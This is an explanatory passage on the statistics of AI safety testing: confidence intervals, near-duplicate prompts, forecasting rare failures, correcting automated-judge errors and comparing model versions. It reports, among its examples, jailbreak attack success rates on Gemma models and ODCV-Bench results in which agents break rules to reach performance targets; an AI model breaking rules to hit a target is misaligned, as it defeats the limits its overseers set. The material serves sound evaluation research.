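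Miller recommends the normal interval for evaluations in general. He relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that many evaluations are too small for this approximation. They simulated test results for models with true success rates anywhere between 0 and 100%, and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval performed well even with very few questions.

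Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from an assumption about which rates are plausible and update it with the results. If every rate is equally plausible at the start, ten passes in ten tests give a 95% interval of 71.5% to 99.8%, close to Wilson's. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is a third option, but they consider it wider than necessary.

Miller assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal interval works when its assumptions hold, so the disagreement is fairly narrow. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a minimum sample size and argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse for large samples. Their case is stronger in safety testing because pass rates are usually close to 100%, where the normal interval is least reliable. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 98% and a category has 100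 test cases. The model will pass all 100 about 13% of the time, and the normal interval will then contain only 100%, which excludes the true rate. Overall, the normal interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the Wilson interval. For the whole suite of 400 cases, the two intervals differ by half a percentage point or less, so the choice matters mainly for categories.

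### One suite or all similar prompts

An interval also depends on what the team wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions that could have been in a test of that kind.

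Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different intervals because the choice of questions is a source of chance only for the latter. In Miller's notation, the variance for benchmark accuracy is E(σ²)/(Kn), with no Var(x) term. The earlier model that always fails one goal in 100 and always passes the rest has a pass rate of exactly 99% on those 100 goals, and repeat runs would not change it. Its pass rate on similar goals is much less certain, with a Wilson interval of 94.6% to 99.8%.

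A safety team can use benchmark accuracy to check that a model still withstands a fixed list of known attacks, but it needs generalized accuracy to make a claim about how the model handles a type of risk. The intervals in the table above are for generalized accuracy. The invented suite has only one response to each prompt, so the team can't measure how much responses to the same prompt vary, and therefore can't calculate the narrower interval for benchmark accuracy. Analysts who use the ordinary standard error for benchmark accuracy report an interval that is too wide, which is the opposite of the mistake Bowyer and colleagues warn about.

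Keller and colleagues tested another approach, the generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each LLM. They applied it to results from 22 leading LLMs on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (advanced science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. The method requires more assumptions than averaging does, and an analyst can check some of them against the data.

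The mixed models also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of LLMs averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables of data, the LLMs were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some than on others. On a task about logical fallacies, they were less consistent on each question, but their scores varied less between questions. To get a more precise score, an evaluator would add questions to the table task and run the fallacy task more times.

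All three benchmarks measure capability, not safety. A safety suite with a pass rate near 100% has few failures from which to estimate each prompt's difficulty, so it may not see the same gain in precision.

### What a perfect score establishes

Version 2 passed all ten test cases in category E. To see how much that rules out, suppose the true failure rate is f. The chance of n passes in a row is (1 − f)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

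(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model passes all ten prompts in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 25.9%. A model that fails on a quarter of such prompts would still pass all ten about one time in 18. If a model passes all 300 prompts in a larger test, the bound is about 1%.

A shortcut, the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer. Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is approximately −f, so f ≈ 3/n. To support a claim that a model fails at most once in 10,000 prompts, a team would need about 30,000 passes (29,956 by the exact equation) and no failures. With one failure, it would need about 47,400 tests.

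*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares such requirements with eight published test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 items. A perfect score on 2,100 independent tests puts the failure rate below about one in 700. For AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the bound is one in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench.

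Kaur still sees some value in perfect scores. A perfect score on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely from a model that fails on 0.5% of prompts as from one that fails on 1%, so it is strong evidence that the model is the safer of the two. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, it is only about 1.3 times as likely from the safer model. The same suite can therefore be adequate for detecting a common failure, such as insulting language, and nearly useless for a rare and catastrophic one.

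Instead of running more prompts, a team can use a test that better separates unsafe models from acceptable ones. Kaur gives the illustrative example of an attack campaign that draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is unsafe. A fixed set of prompts with failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 tests without a failure to provide as much evidence. But the team has to measure the 90% success rate on a model it knows is unsafe, and estimate how often the campaign succeeds against acceptable models. A campaign also counts as only one trial, however many prompts it includes, because the attacker chooses each prompt based on the last response.

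The same reasoning applies to repeated tests of a single prompt. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures in three responses. Three passes only lower the upper bound on a prompt's failure rate to 63%, so they are very weak evidence that the prompt is safe.

### Why near-duplicate prompts add less information

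All these formulas assume independent test cases. Many suites break this assumption because their writers start with a few scenarios and reword each one many times. If a model refuses one request for help with a phishing email, it will probably refuse the same request with a different bank's name, so the second pass adds little information.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If the 100 test cases in category B are ten scenarios worded ten ways each, a ρ of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9, so the 100 prompts provide about as much information as 53 independent ones. With a ρ of 0.74, they provide about as much as 13.

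The higher value comes from real data. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 problems from a benchmark with many versions of the same school mathematics problems. The standard deviation of the score between sets was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from only ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about equally wide, so the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%. On a benchmark of programming tasks, tasks from the same software project had a typical correlation of only about 0.03. These were capability tests, and families of safety prompts could have a correlation anywhere between the higher value and 0.03, so a team has to measure its own.

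If the team has recorded which prompts belong together, it can use the clustered standard error, which Miller recommends:

√[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the overall pass rate, and s_i and s_j are the scores of two different prompts in the same group. The sum covers every such pair, counted in both orders. When prompts in a group tend to pass or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Suppose the 30 test cases in D are ten scenarios in three wordings each, and the six failures are all three wordings of two scenarios. The standard error then rises from 7.3 to 12.6 points, the same as if D had ten test cases. On a reading benchmark with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one.

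This correction is unreliable when there are few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on it did not reach their stated accuracy in small samples, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups was accurate at every sample size. Qiu tried a related method, resampling whole templates, and with ten templates the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. Estimating the correlation from earlier results on other questions and widening the ordinary interval to match worked better, with intervals that contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. A safety team that has tested earlier versions could do the same, but it should be cautious about extending the method to repeated attempts. For the chance of at least one success in 16 tries, Qiu's corrected intervals contained the true score as little as 76% of the time.

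Several responses to one prompt also form a group. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur discusses, reports a test of 328 prompts with five responses each. On four of the prompts, the model gave at least one response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt counts once, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive one.

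### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Thirty thousand tests may be feasible, but they will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in ten million prompts, and a popular chatbot receives billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from prompts that have not yet produced one. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The prompts with the highest probabilities show how close the model is to failing, even if they have passed every test.

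The method converts each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer prompts. Suppose p is about 10^−5 for the riskiest prompt in 100 and 10^−4 for the riskiest in 1,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 5 to 4, a factor of 0.8. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in prompts, to 3.2 for 10,000 and 2.56 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then produce the behaviour about once in 360 responses.

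Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of this kind, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and assumed that the prompts in use would resemble those in the test, which is no longer true when attackers change their methods.

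Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later found a more serious weakness. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, they applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, in one of the worse cases by a factor of about 60. According to their analysis, the forecast could be too low because the line curves upwards beyond the test data, or because the prompts in use include a rare and dangerous kind that the test missed by chance. No method can correct for the missing kind if the common prompts carry no information about it.

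Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model instead, so that its riskiest prompts follow the line. In two artificial settings, a game with a secret password and a maze with rare traps, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 without making the worst cases more dangerous. The largest language model they trained this way had only 8 billion parameters. For now, a high forecast from the original method is a good reason to investigate, but a low one is weak reassurance.

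Any such forecast needs accurate probabilities for individual prompts, which take many samples to estimate directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces that number with importance sampling. The method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, samples from the altered model, and then corrects for the alteration. A harmful response that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so most outside testers of commercial models can't use it. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording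 could shift a prompt's probability of producing a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to another.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) predicts the minimum number of responses a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. A developer could use this minimum to set usage limits.

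### Reporting the uncertainty

NIST has also drafted general guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on running automated benchmarks and reporting the results. NIST announced the first public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. There is no known final version, and the practices are voluntary. The draft focuses on capability tests, although NIST notes that many of the practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness.

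The analysis advice in NIST's draft AI 800-2 starts from two sources of chance, the sampling of responses and the hypothetical sampling of test items. The draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It also advises evaluators to qualify their claims. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement. According to the comment, repeated runs show whether a model always fails the same tasks, in which case a developer can look for the cause, or fails different ones each time.

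For the invented suite, a report of this kind would give version 2's result as 386 of 400 test cases passed, with one response to each, a rate of 96.5% with a 95% Wilson interval of 94.2% to 97.9%. It would give the same details for each category and state how many distinct scenarios the prompts came from. This takes almost no extra work, since the team already has the numbers. Yet when Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures from leading developers, only one result included both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of tests, and none of the documents gave the correlation between related prompts.

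## How errors by the automated judge distort the rate

In the invented suite, the judge failed version 2 on 14 of 400 test cases. It may have failed some harmless responses and passed some harmful ones. Adding test cases narrows the confidence interval without removing this error, so a large suite can give a precise but wrong pass rate.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

A rule-based judge is a program that searches each response for fixed patterns, usually refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that". It passes the response if it finds one and fails it otherwise. This takes little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same text, but models phrase refusals differently, so a rule that works for one model can misclassify another's responses. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) used an LLM to reread replies that simple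 text matching had sorted into refusals and answers. The matching errors differed so much between models that the comparison across models was uninterpretable for two of them.

A judge that looks only for refusals also counts harmless answers as failures. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) attacked four generations of Google's Gemma models with prompts that an automated search had adapted to each one. In the first version of the paper, Mitra counted every non-refusal as a successful attack. The revised version also requires harmful content, which lowers the attack success rate from 68.7% to 33.7% for Gemma 3 and from 33.9% to 12.3% for Gemma 4.

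A classifier is a model that developers have trained specifically to label responses. The one supplied with HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, reads the request and the response and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the response is harmful. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, calculates its score as

p(Yes) / [p(Yes) + p(No)]

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to each answer. A score above one half is a fail. A team could lower that threshold to catch more harmful responses, but it would then fail more safe ones too.

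An LLM judge is a general chat model with written marking instructions. A team can adapt it to a new policy by rewriting the instructions, but even small changes can alter its verdicts. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, a judge called Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for every compliant response it wrongly flagged. With a few marked examples in its instructions, the ratio fell to about five to one.

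Randomness in an LLM judge's output also affects its verdicts. When Monteuuis and colleagues applied their all-or-nothing rule with the judge's temperature at zero, the verdicts never changed. At a temperature of 1, the success rate of one attack over ten evaluations dropped from 86% to 32%. The size of the drop is uncertain because the test was small. A temperature of zero makes verdicts repeatable but not necessarily correct. Teams should fix the judge's temperature and report it.

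### From the true rate to the reported rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as failures, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it marks as failures. Let a be the model's true failure rate. Real failures make up a share a of all responses, and the judge catches TPR × a. Safe responses make up the remaining 1 − a, and the judge wrongly fails FPR × (1 − a). Adding the two gives

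observed failure rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.02, and grades 10,000 responses from a model with a true failure rate of 1%.

| | Judge marks fail | Judge marks pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe responses | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The reported failure rate is 2.88%, nearly three times the true rate of 1%, and about 69% of the reported failures are false. The judge wrongly flags only one in 50 safe responses, but safe responses outnumber real failures 99 to 1.

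If the true rate doubles to 2%, the reported rate rises by less than a third, to 3.76%, and a team might dismiss the increase. Even a model that never failed would have a reported rate of 2%.

With this judge, the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below 16.7% and too low when it is above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the general formula for this crossover point as FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). The same judge could therefore make a model look worse than it is on routine prompts and better than it is under a strong attack.

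False positives accumulate when a test allows many attempts at each harmful goal and counts the goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds. If the judge wrongly marks 2% of safe responses as harmful, independently each time, then 100 safe responses to one goal will produce at least one reported success 87% of the time, and a model that never gave a harmful answer would have a reported attack success rate of about 87%.

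### Why equal accuracy does not make a comparison fair

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail on half of all attacks. The judge is 80% accurate on each, yet it reports an attack success rate of 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. Those figures imply the following error rates:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
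| True attack success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reported attack success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge's accuracy counts missed failures and false alarms alike, but missed failures lower the reported failure rate and false alarms raise it. On system A, the judge mostly misses failures, while on B it mostly raises false alarms. Accuracy is even less informative when failures are rare, since a judge that passed everything would be 99% accurate on a model that fails 1% of the time.

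High overall agreement between two judges can hide frequent disagreement about which responses are unsafe. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Meta's classifier Llama Guard and a judge based on a DeepSeek model agreed on 361 of 400 responses (90.25%), but most of these were responses that both marked as safe. Llama Guard marked 62 responses as unsafe, and the other judge agreed on only 36 of them.

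In practice, judges' error rates vary by model and by attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely that both a rule-based judge and GPT-4 often marked as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. They also suggest that attacks which add meaningless strings to a prompt may cause more false alarms, because the strings can make the model produce incoherent text that judges mistake for compliance. These false alarms would make such an attack look more effective than it is.

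### How reliable judges are in practice

Gao compared the labels of four automated judges with the majority labels of three people on 596 responses to HarmBench requests. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Three general-purpose models used as LLM judges were usually right when they flagged a response, but they caught only 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful ones. These figures imply that people labeled about 45% of the responses harmful, while the classifier would flag 53% and the LLM judges 36%, 8% and 3%. The choice of judge could therefore make a very unsafe model appear safe. However, the LLM judges were all small open models, and Gao did not tune their instructions.

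The classifier did much worse in a larger study of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 HarmBench requests, both in plain form and with four kinds of attack. People used a five-point scale, from full refusal to full compliance, to label 6,642 responses that another automated judge had flagged. Only 1,437 (22%) showed partial compliance or worse, which the study counted as harmful.

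Schwinn and colleagues then tested four open judges on a set of responses, half harmful and half harmless, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better. The HarmBench classifier, which was 90% accurate on Gao's sample, scored 45% on plain requests to one model and 58% on plain requests to another. Moving one judge's threshold did not help, because its scores barely separated harmful responses from harmless ones.

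These results should alarm anyone who ranks attacks, but they don't mean that judges are usually no better than chance. People labelled only responses that a judge had already flagged, which left out the many plain refusals that are easy to mark. The findings therefore cover hard cases, with responses from fairly small models and verdicts from small open judges. Those cases matter most when an attack generates thousands of responses and keeps whichever one the judge marks as harmful. In one comparison, such an attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

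Stronger judges do better on a broader sample. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected 11,100 human-labelled responses from 11 model configurations and 12 attack methods, counting plain requests as one method. They measured each judge's agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-4o scored 0.76, while the classifier Llama Guard 3 scored about zero. GPT-4o's score may be inflated because its own scores helped decide which labels were rechecked. A response went to further human review when the first human score and the scores from GPT-4o and a DeepSeek judge were more than two points apart, so a human error that both models shared would not have been corrected.

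Newer models can still raise many false alarms in ambiguous settings. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 judge configurations on conversations between people and AI companions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9% of the harmless conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 23%, GPT-5.4 flagged 26% and Mistral Medium 3 flagged 90%. A low false positive rate is good only if the judge also catches the harmful conversations.

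Judges are more consistent when the question is narrow. In Mitra's study, a larger model checked 52 of the first judge's verdicts. The two judges agreed in 96% of cases on whether the response was a refusal, but the larger model confirmed only 34 of 46 harmful labels. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* recommends dividing each task into specific yes-or-no conditions, and notes that this improves agreement with people. The institute's own tasks had 5 to 15 conditions each. This method works better for checking whether an agent emailed a customer's address to the wrong person than for open questions about whether advice is harmful.

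People also find some responses hard to label. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 responses and settled their disagreements, but they could clearly label only 132 as passes or failures. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of those and Llama Guard on 102. The sample deliberately included many responses that automated judges had disagreed on, so ordinary responses would be easier. Still, a team that wants a "true" failure rate first has to decide how to count partial compliance.

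### Correcting the reported rate

If a team knows the judge's error rates, it can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

a = (observed failure rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the earlier error rates, the formula corrects an observed rate of 3.76% to 2%. This correction is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator and dates from 1978, when it was used in medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivation.

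If the same judge had marked the invented suite, correcting for its errors would lower the failure rate from 4.75% to 3.1% for version 1 and from 3.5% to 1.7% for version 2. In category D, the correction hardly changes version 2's failure rate of 20%, because false alarms are a small part of it. In category E, where version 2 had no reported failures, the formula gives −2.3%, because it subtracts the average number of false alarms even from a small category that happened to have none. A negative rate is impossible, so analysts replace it with zero.

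To estimate TPR and FPR, people have to label a sample of responses that the judge has also marked. Any error in those estimates carries over into the corrected rate. The standard error that Lee and colleagues use, rewritten here for failures, is

√[r(1 − r)/n + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)

Here r is the observed failure rate on n test cases, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of real failures and safe responses in the labelled sample. For version 2, with 50 labelled failures and 200 labelled safe responses, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.9 before the correction. With unlimited test cases it would still be 1.1 points, because the labelled sample would be no larger.

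Most of the added uncertainty comes from the FPR, because nearly all responses are safe. An approximation by Lee and colleagues gives the best split for this example as about 12 labelled safe responses for every labelled failure. Real failures are also hard to find. In the table of 10,000 responses, only 10 of the 9,712 passes are real failures, so a random sample of 300 passes would probably contain none and would be of little use for estimating how many the judge misses. The team could add failures from deliberate attacks, but it would have to assume that the judge catches these as often as other failures.

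A team that has human labels could estimate the failure rate from those alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when using the judge as well gives a more precise estimate, assuming a large labelled sample and unlimited judged responses. If the judge is right 95% of the time on both failures and safe responses, the corrected rate is more precise only when the true failure rate is between about 6% and 94%. If the judge is right 99% of the time, the lower limit is about 1%. Many safety suites have failure rates below these limits. An automated judge is still useful for finding individual failures in such a suite, but human labels on a random sample may give a better estimate of the rate.

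### When the correction becomes unstable

The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so it magnifies every error when that difference is small. The table shows how much the corrected rate changes if the observed rate is wrong by one percentage point.

| Judge | TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR | Movement in corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 1.1 points |
| System B in Chouldechova and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.7 points |
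| Phi-3.5-mini, from Gao's figures | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 1.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B, from Gao's figures | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 19 points |

If the judge flagged failures and safe responses equally often, its verdicts would contain no information about the true rate.

Correcting for judge errors can also make a comparison less accurate if the team takes the judge's error rates on one model and applies them to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, which wrongly ruled out a Gemma lead. The shared rates were unsuitable because the judge was much worse at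 telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (TPR − FPR of 0.09) than for Qwen (0.38).

Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 15 points. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust for differences between the labelled sample and the full suite. When the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks and the estimate relies mainly on the human labels.

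Lee and colleagues defend reusing a judge's error rates when its chance of error depends only on whether a response is truly acceptable. The correction then works even if the labelled sample has a different share of failures from the suite, whereas the basic form of PPI becomes biased. Fiedler's results show that this assumption can fail badly between models. Safety teams have particular reason to doubt it, because developers often change how a model refuses, and a judge may score the new style differently. It is safer to label a fresh sample for each model version and report both error rates with their intervals. Replacing the judge partway through a trend would also require new estimates.

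The same assumption appears outside safety testing. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from scientific peer reviews were similar. The researchers estimated its error rates from 164 labelled pairs and applied them to 65,704 pairs. They recalculated the result 10,000 times with resampled papers and error rates, so the interval includes the uncertainty from both. But none of the labelled pairs came from two human reviewers, so resampling could not test whether the error rates applied to such pairs.

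When human labels are scarce, limiting the judge's error rates to plausible values can make the estimated failure rate less variable. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate together with the judge's true and false positive rates, keeping the latter two within ranges calculated from the labelled sample. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that also assumed the same error rates for all responses. Allowing the error rates to vary with the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. However, the method can introduce bias if the ranges exclude the true error rates.

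### Panels of judges

A team might instead ask several models to judge each response and take a majority vote. This works well if the judges make independent mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with labels from 100 people per item. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. The formula for near-duplicate prompts applies here too, and gives an effective number of judges of

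9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

On one set of 1,000 items, a panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On another, the panel scored 77.7% and the best member 84.2%. When all nine judges agreed on an item in the first set, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. These were not safety tasks, but Schwinn and colleagues found the same problem in judging responses to attacks, where their judges agreed almost unanimously on some harmful requests and were consistently wrong.

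Giving the judges different roles may help more than adding votes. In Lin and colleagues' system, one agent argues that a response is unsafe, another defends it, and a third decides. With a 14-billion-parameter model in every role, the system reached a kappa of 0.73, close to GPT-4o's 0.76, at less than half the cost. An earlier multi-agent system scored 0.55 with the same model.

A panel of judges can also help a team decide which responses people should check, since disagreement often marks a borderline case. The team should still include a random sample of unanimous verdicts, because mistakes that all the judges share don't cause disagreement.

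## Deciding whether a new version is less safe than the last

In category D of the invented suite, the pass rate fell from 96.7% to 80%. Because both versions answered the same 30 prompts, a team can compare the verdicts test by test, setting aside the prompts that both versions pass or both fail and looking at those that one passes and the other fails. Checking only whether the confidence intervals around the two rates overlap would waste that information.

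Suppose a baseline fails 12 of 400 test cases and its successor fails 20. If the successor fails the same 12 plus eight more, all eight changed verdicts are for the worse, which would rarely happen by chance. If it passes the old 12 and fails 20 different ones, 32 verdicts have changed, 20 for the worse and 12 for the better, and chance could plausibly produce a split that close to even. The pass rates are 97% and 95% in both situations, so the team can't use them to tell the two apart.

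### Flips and the exact McNemar test

A flip is a test case whose verdict differs between two versions. In category D, six passes became failures and one failure became a pass.

| | Version 2 passes | Version 2 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 passes | 23 | 6 | 29 |
| Version 1 fails | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 6 | 30 |

The exact McNemar test uses only the flips. If the versions are equally safe on this kind of prompt, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a fair coin. Let b be the number of flips from pass to fail, c the number from fail to pass, and k the larger of the two. The two-sided p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction:

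p = 2 × [C(b + c, k) + C(b + c, k + 1) + … + C(b + c, b + c)] / 2^(b + c)

If b and c are equal, p is 1. For category D, p is 2 × (7 + 1) / 128 = 0.125. By convention, a result is statistically significant if p is below 0.05, so category D's fall of 16.7 percentage points is not significant. In the example with 400 test cases, p is 0.008 if there are eight flips, all in the same direction, and 0.22 if there are 32 flips, split 20 to 12.

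Small categories can rarely produce a significant result. Five flips in one direction and none in the other give a p-value of 0.0625, and six give 0.031. A significant decline therefore requires at least six new failures, or eight if one test case has improved. In category E, version 2 would have to fail six of the ten test cases for the decline to be significant.

Few developers publish flip counts. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) reports them for models of different sizes in the same family. Its benchmark, ODCV-Bench, gives an agent a performance target that it can reach only by breaking a rule. In each of two families, 66 of 80 runs had the same verdict for both sizes. When the larger model replaced the smaller one, 10 runs in OpenAI's gpt-oss family flipped to unsafe behaviour and 4 to safe behaviour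 (p = 0.18). In Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family, 1 run flipped to unsafe behaviour and 13 to safe behaviour (p = 0.002).

Some flips would occur even if a team tested the same model twice. A prompt that the model fails with probability p will flip between two runs with probability 2p(1 − p), or half the time if p is one half. Chance flips tend to cancel out, so they don't invalidate the test, but they can hide a real decline. Running the baseline twice shows how many to expect. Sampling several responses to each prompt reduces them and lets the team compare each prompt's pass rate across versions instead of a single verdict.

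The McNemar test also assumes that the flips are independent. If the six new failures in D were three wordings of each of two scenarios, the evidence would be closer to two flips than to six. Each of the 40 scenarios in ODCV-Bench comes in two wordings, so the p-values above overstate the evidence somewhat. Li and colleagues solve this in their main comparisons with a paired bootstrap. They draw 40 scenarios at random, allowing repeats and keeping both wordings together, and recalculate the difference between two models. They repeat this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the 95% confidence interval.

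Their results show that comparing separate intervals can mislead. Grok 4.20 broke rules in 62.8% of runs, with an interval of 48.7% to 76.2%, and Qwen3.6-27B in 43.8%, with an interval of 30.0% to 57.5%. Those intervals overlap, yet the paired interval for the difference runs from 5.2 to 32.9 points, which excludes zero. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI reports a test of gender stereotypes, where lower is better, on which the score rose from 0.0072 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.0101. The company concluded that there was no statistically meaningful difference because the confidence intervals overlapped, which may be right but doesn't follow from the overlap.

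### What a non-significant result leaves open

A p-value of 0.125 means that if the two versions were equally safe, one in eight comparisons with seven flips would produce a split at least this uneven. This doesn't show that the versions are equally safe. A score interval for paired data, which works on the same principle as the Wilson interval, ranges from a rise of about one point to a fall of about 35 for the true change in category D, so the results are almost equally consistent with a harmless fluctuation and a severe decline.

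Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real change of a given size. Suppose the flips in D reflect the true rates, so that 20% of such prompts go from pass to fail and 3.3% go the other way. A test with 30 prompts would find a significant decline only about 32% of the time. The table shows roughly how many prompts would be needed to raise this power to 80%.

| Pass to fail | Fail to pass | Net decline | Test cases needed |
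|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3% | 16.7 points | 70 |
| 6% | 1% | 5 points | 240 |
| 3% | 1% | 2 points | 830 |
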